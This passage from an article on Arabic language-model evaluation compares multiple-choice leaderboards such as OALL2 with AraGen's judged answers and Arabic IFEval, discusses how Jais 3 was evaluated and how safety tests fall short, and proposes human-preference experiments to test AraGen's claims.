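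They also said the drop was statistically insignificant, so it doesn't show that the extra training was harmful or useless. AraGen could easily miss a real improvement of two or three points, which a longer multiple-choice test would detect. Results from one model aren't enough to tell whether OALL scores rose without real improvement or AraGen was too short to detect it.

SILMA-9B, the further-trained version of Gemma-2-9B, shows more clearly that likelihood scores can mislead. *Jais 2* reports that SILMA scores 15 points higher than Gemma on ArabicMMLU but 35 points lower on AlGhafa. The further training probably changed how the model responds to particular question formats. It is less likely to have taught the model so much about school subjects and also ruined its reading.

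### Instructions that a program can check

A program scores Inception's Arabic IFEval, so the test needs neither answer options nor a judge. Its instructions include keeping to a length limit, writing without commas and avoiding the letter alif. The test is based on Google's IFEval, which has about 500 English prompts. Inception adapted about 300 of them, dropped or replaced instructions that made no sense in Arabic, and added instructions about Arabic spelling, vowel marks and word roots. Linguists then checked the prompts.

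The main score is the share of prompts for which a model follows every instruction. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, therefore gets a prompt with three instructions completely right only 73% of the time. A second score is the share of individual instructions the model follows. On Inception's model card for Jais 2 8B, Qwen2.5-7B follows every instruction in 46.0% of the Arabic prompts, but 55.9% of the individual instructions.

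Five models have published scores on both Arabic IFEval and AraGen 03-25, in percent:

| Model | Arabic IFEval, full prompts | AraGen 03-25, 3C3H |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5 | 55.60 |
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 57.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.1 | 40.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.3 | 43.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.1 | 44.79 |

GPT-4o-mini trails GPT-4o by less than 3 points on Arabic IFEval, which tests instruction following, and by nearly 17 on AraGen. It follows instructions almost as reliably but has much less knowledge. Neither score can replace the other, and an organisation that wants a model to reformat its own documents might reasonably give more weight to Arabic IFEval.

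A model that follows instructions well in English may not do so in Arabic. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest English score of the ten models in Inception's table, 88.2%, but scored only 58.2% in Arabic.

The program can't check whether a reply is true or sensible, and errors in its stored data can make its results wrong. In one of Inception's published examples, the prompt sets a limit of 120 words, but the program's stored limit is 500, so a 400-word reply would break the instruction and still pass. The program applies such a mistake equally to every model, which makes it fairer than a biased judge but no more accurate.

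### What Jais 3 uses instead

Inception42 and its partners combined the approaches when evaluating their newest model. *Jais 3* used existing multiple-choice questions but let the models answer freely, with as much reasoning as they liked. A judge then found the final answer in each reply and compared it with the answer key.

This removes the mismatch between likelihood scoring and reasoning models. It also gives the judge an easier task than AraGen's, since matching a final choice with a key leaves less room for opinion than rating helpfulness. But a clear two-line answer and a rambling page get the same mark if they end with the same option, so the method measures knowledge but hardly measures usability.

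*MBZUAI, Inception42 launch Jais 3 Arabic AI models* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that the developers used an audited suite of 24 Arabic benchmarks and released it with the models in October. Neither WAM nor Gulf News names the benchmarks, so it is unclear whether AraGen is among them. The part of *Jais 3* on problems with Arabic evaluation criticises OALL but doesn't discuss AraGen, although Inception42 runs AraGen.

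### Knowledge, usability and safety

Whether AraGen captures alignment better than multiple-choice tests depends on which part of a chat model's behaviour is in question.

AraGen has little advantage over multiple-choice tests in ranking models by knowledge. Across the 13 shared models, OALL2's average has a rank correlation of 0.92 with AraGen's correctness score. A developer who wants to compare the knowledge of open models that don't depend on reasoning can use the multiple-choice tests, which cost less to run and are far more precise. AraGen's correctness score is still the better guide to how often a model will answer correctly without a list of options.

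Scores on written answers still depend on what a model knows. On the legal questions in Stanford CRFM's enterprise leaderboard, the best score was 99% when the prompt included the relevant statute and 49.5% when it didn't. In both cases, models wrote their answers and a judge marked them, so the difference came from access to the statute.

AraGen's real advantage is that it measures usability. Multiple-choice scores can't show that Falcon's correct answers were less helpful or that Jais 2 8B was wordy. Arabic IFEval measures another part of usability, and its marking is more reliable, but it covers less. AraGen relies on a judge whose helpfulness and conciseness ratings nobody has properly checked against those of Arabic speakers. These ratings also have little influence on the total score, which is why AraGen's overall ranking is so close to OALL2's.

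Safety is the weakest part of both kinds of test. AraTrust has enough questions, but its ranking of the 13 models correlates at 0.85 with their ranking on ArabicMMLU. This may be because developers who train knowledgeable models also take more care over safety, but it is just as possible that capable models easily identify the safe option, however they would behave in a conversation. AraGen tests behaviour more directly because the model has to write the refusal, but its safety set is small and the zeroing rule hides how harmful the wrong answers were. A separate test of written refusals, such as AraSafe, reported in *Jais 3*, is more useful for judging safety than either leaderboard.

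### Testing the claim directly

AraGen's makers define alignment by what users expect and prefer, so the obvious test is to compare both rankings with Arabic speakers' choices. In 2024, TII planned an Arabic chatbot arena that would rate models by users' votes, which could have provided the data. Neither TII's announcement of OALL nor AraGen's launch post compares a ranking with such votes. BALSAM's human ratings cover only correctness, so they can't replace these votes.

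Ordinary votes would be an awkward standard for AraGen, since its makers consider them too easily swayed by style. Voters might also like the long replies that AraGen's judge marks down. A fairer test would ask Arabic speakers which of two models' replies they would rather receive, using only questions that both models had answered correctly. Falcon and Gemma would be a good pair to start with. If people consistently chose Gemma's replies, that would confirm a difference that AraGen's judge detected and OALL2 could not.

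The Jais 3 release makes another experiment possible because it includes checkpoints, or saved copies of each model, from every stage of training. According to Gulf News, the finished 7-billion-parameter model averaged 79.6 on the developers' Arabic evaluations, up from 56.4 for the model they started from. Outside researchers could run the checkpoints on OALL2 and on AraGen's published questions, then have Arabic speakers compare replies from before and after each stage of the later training, which mainly changes how a model responds. If people preferred the later replies and AraGen's ratings rose while OALL2's scores stayed flat, AraGen's makers would have good evidence for their claim. If both scores rose together, OALL2 would have tracked the improvement just as well at a fraction of the cost.
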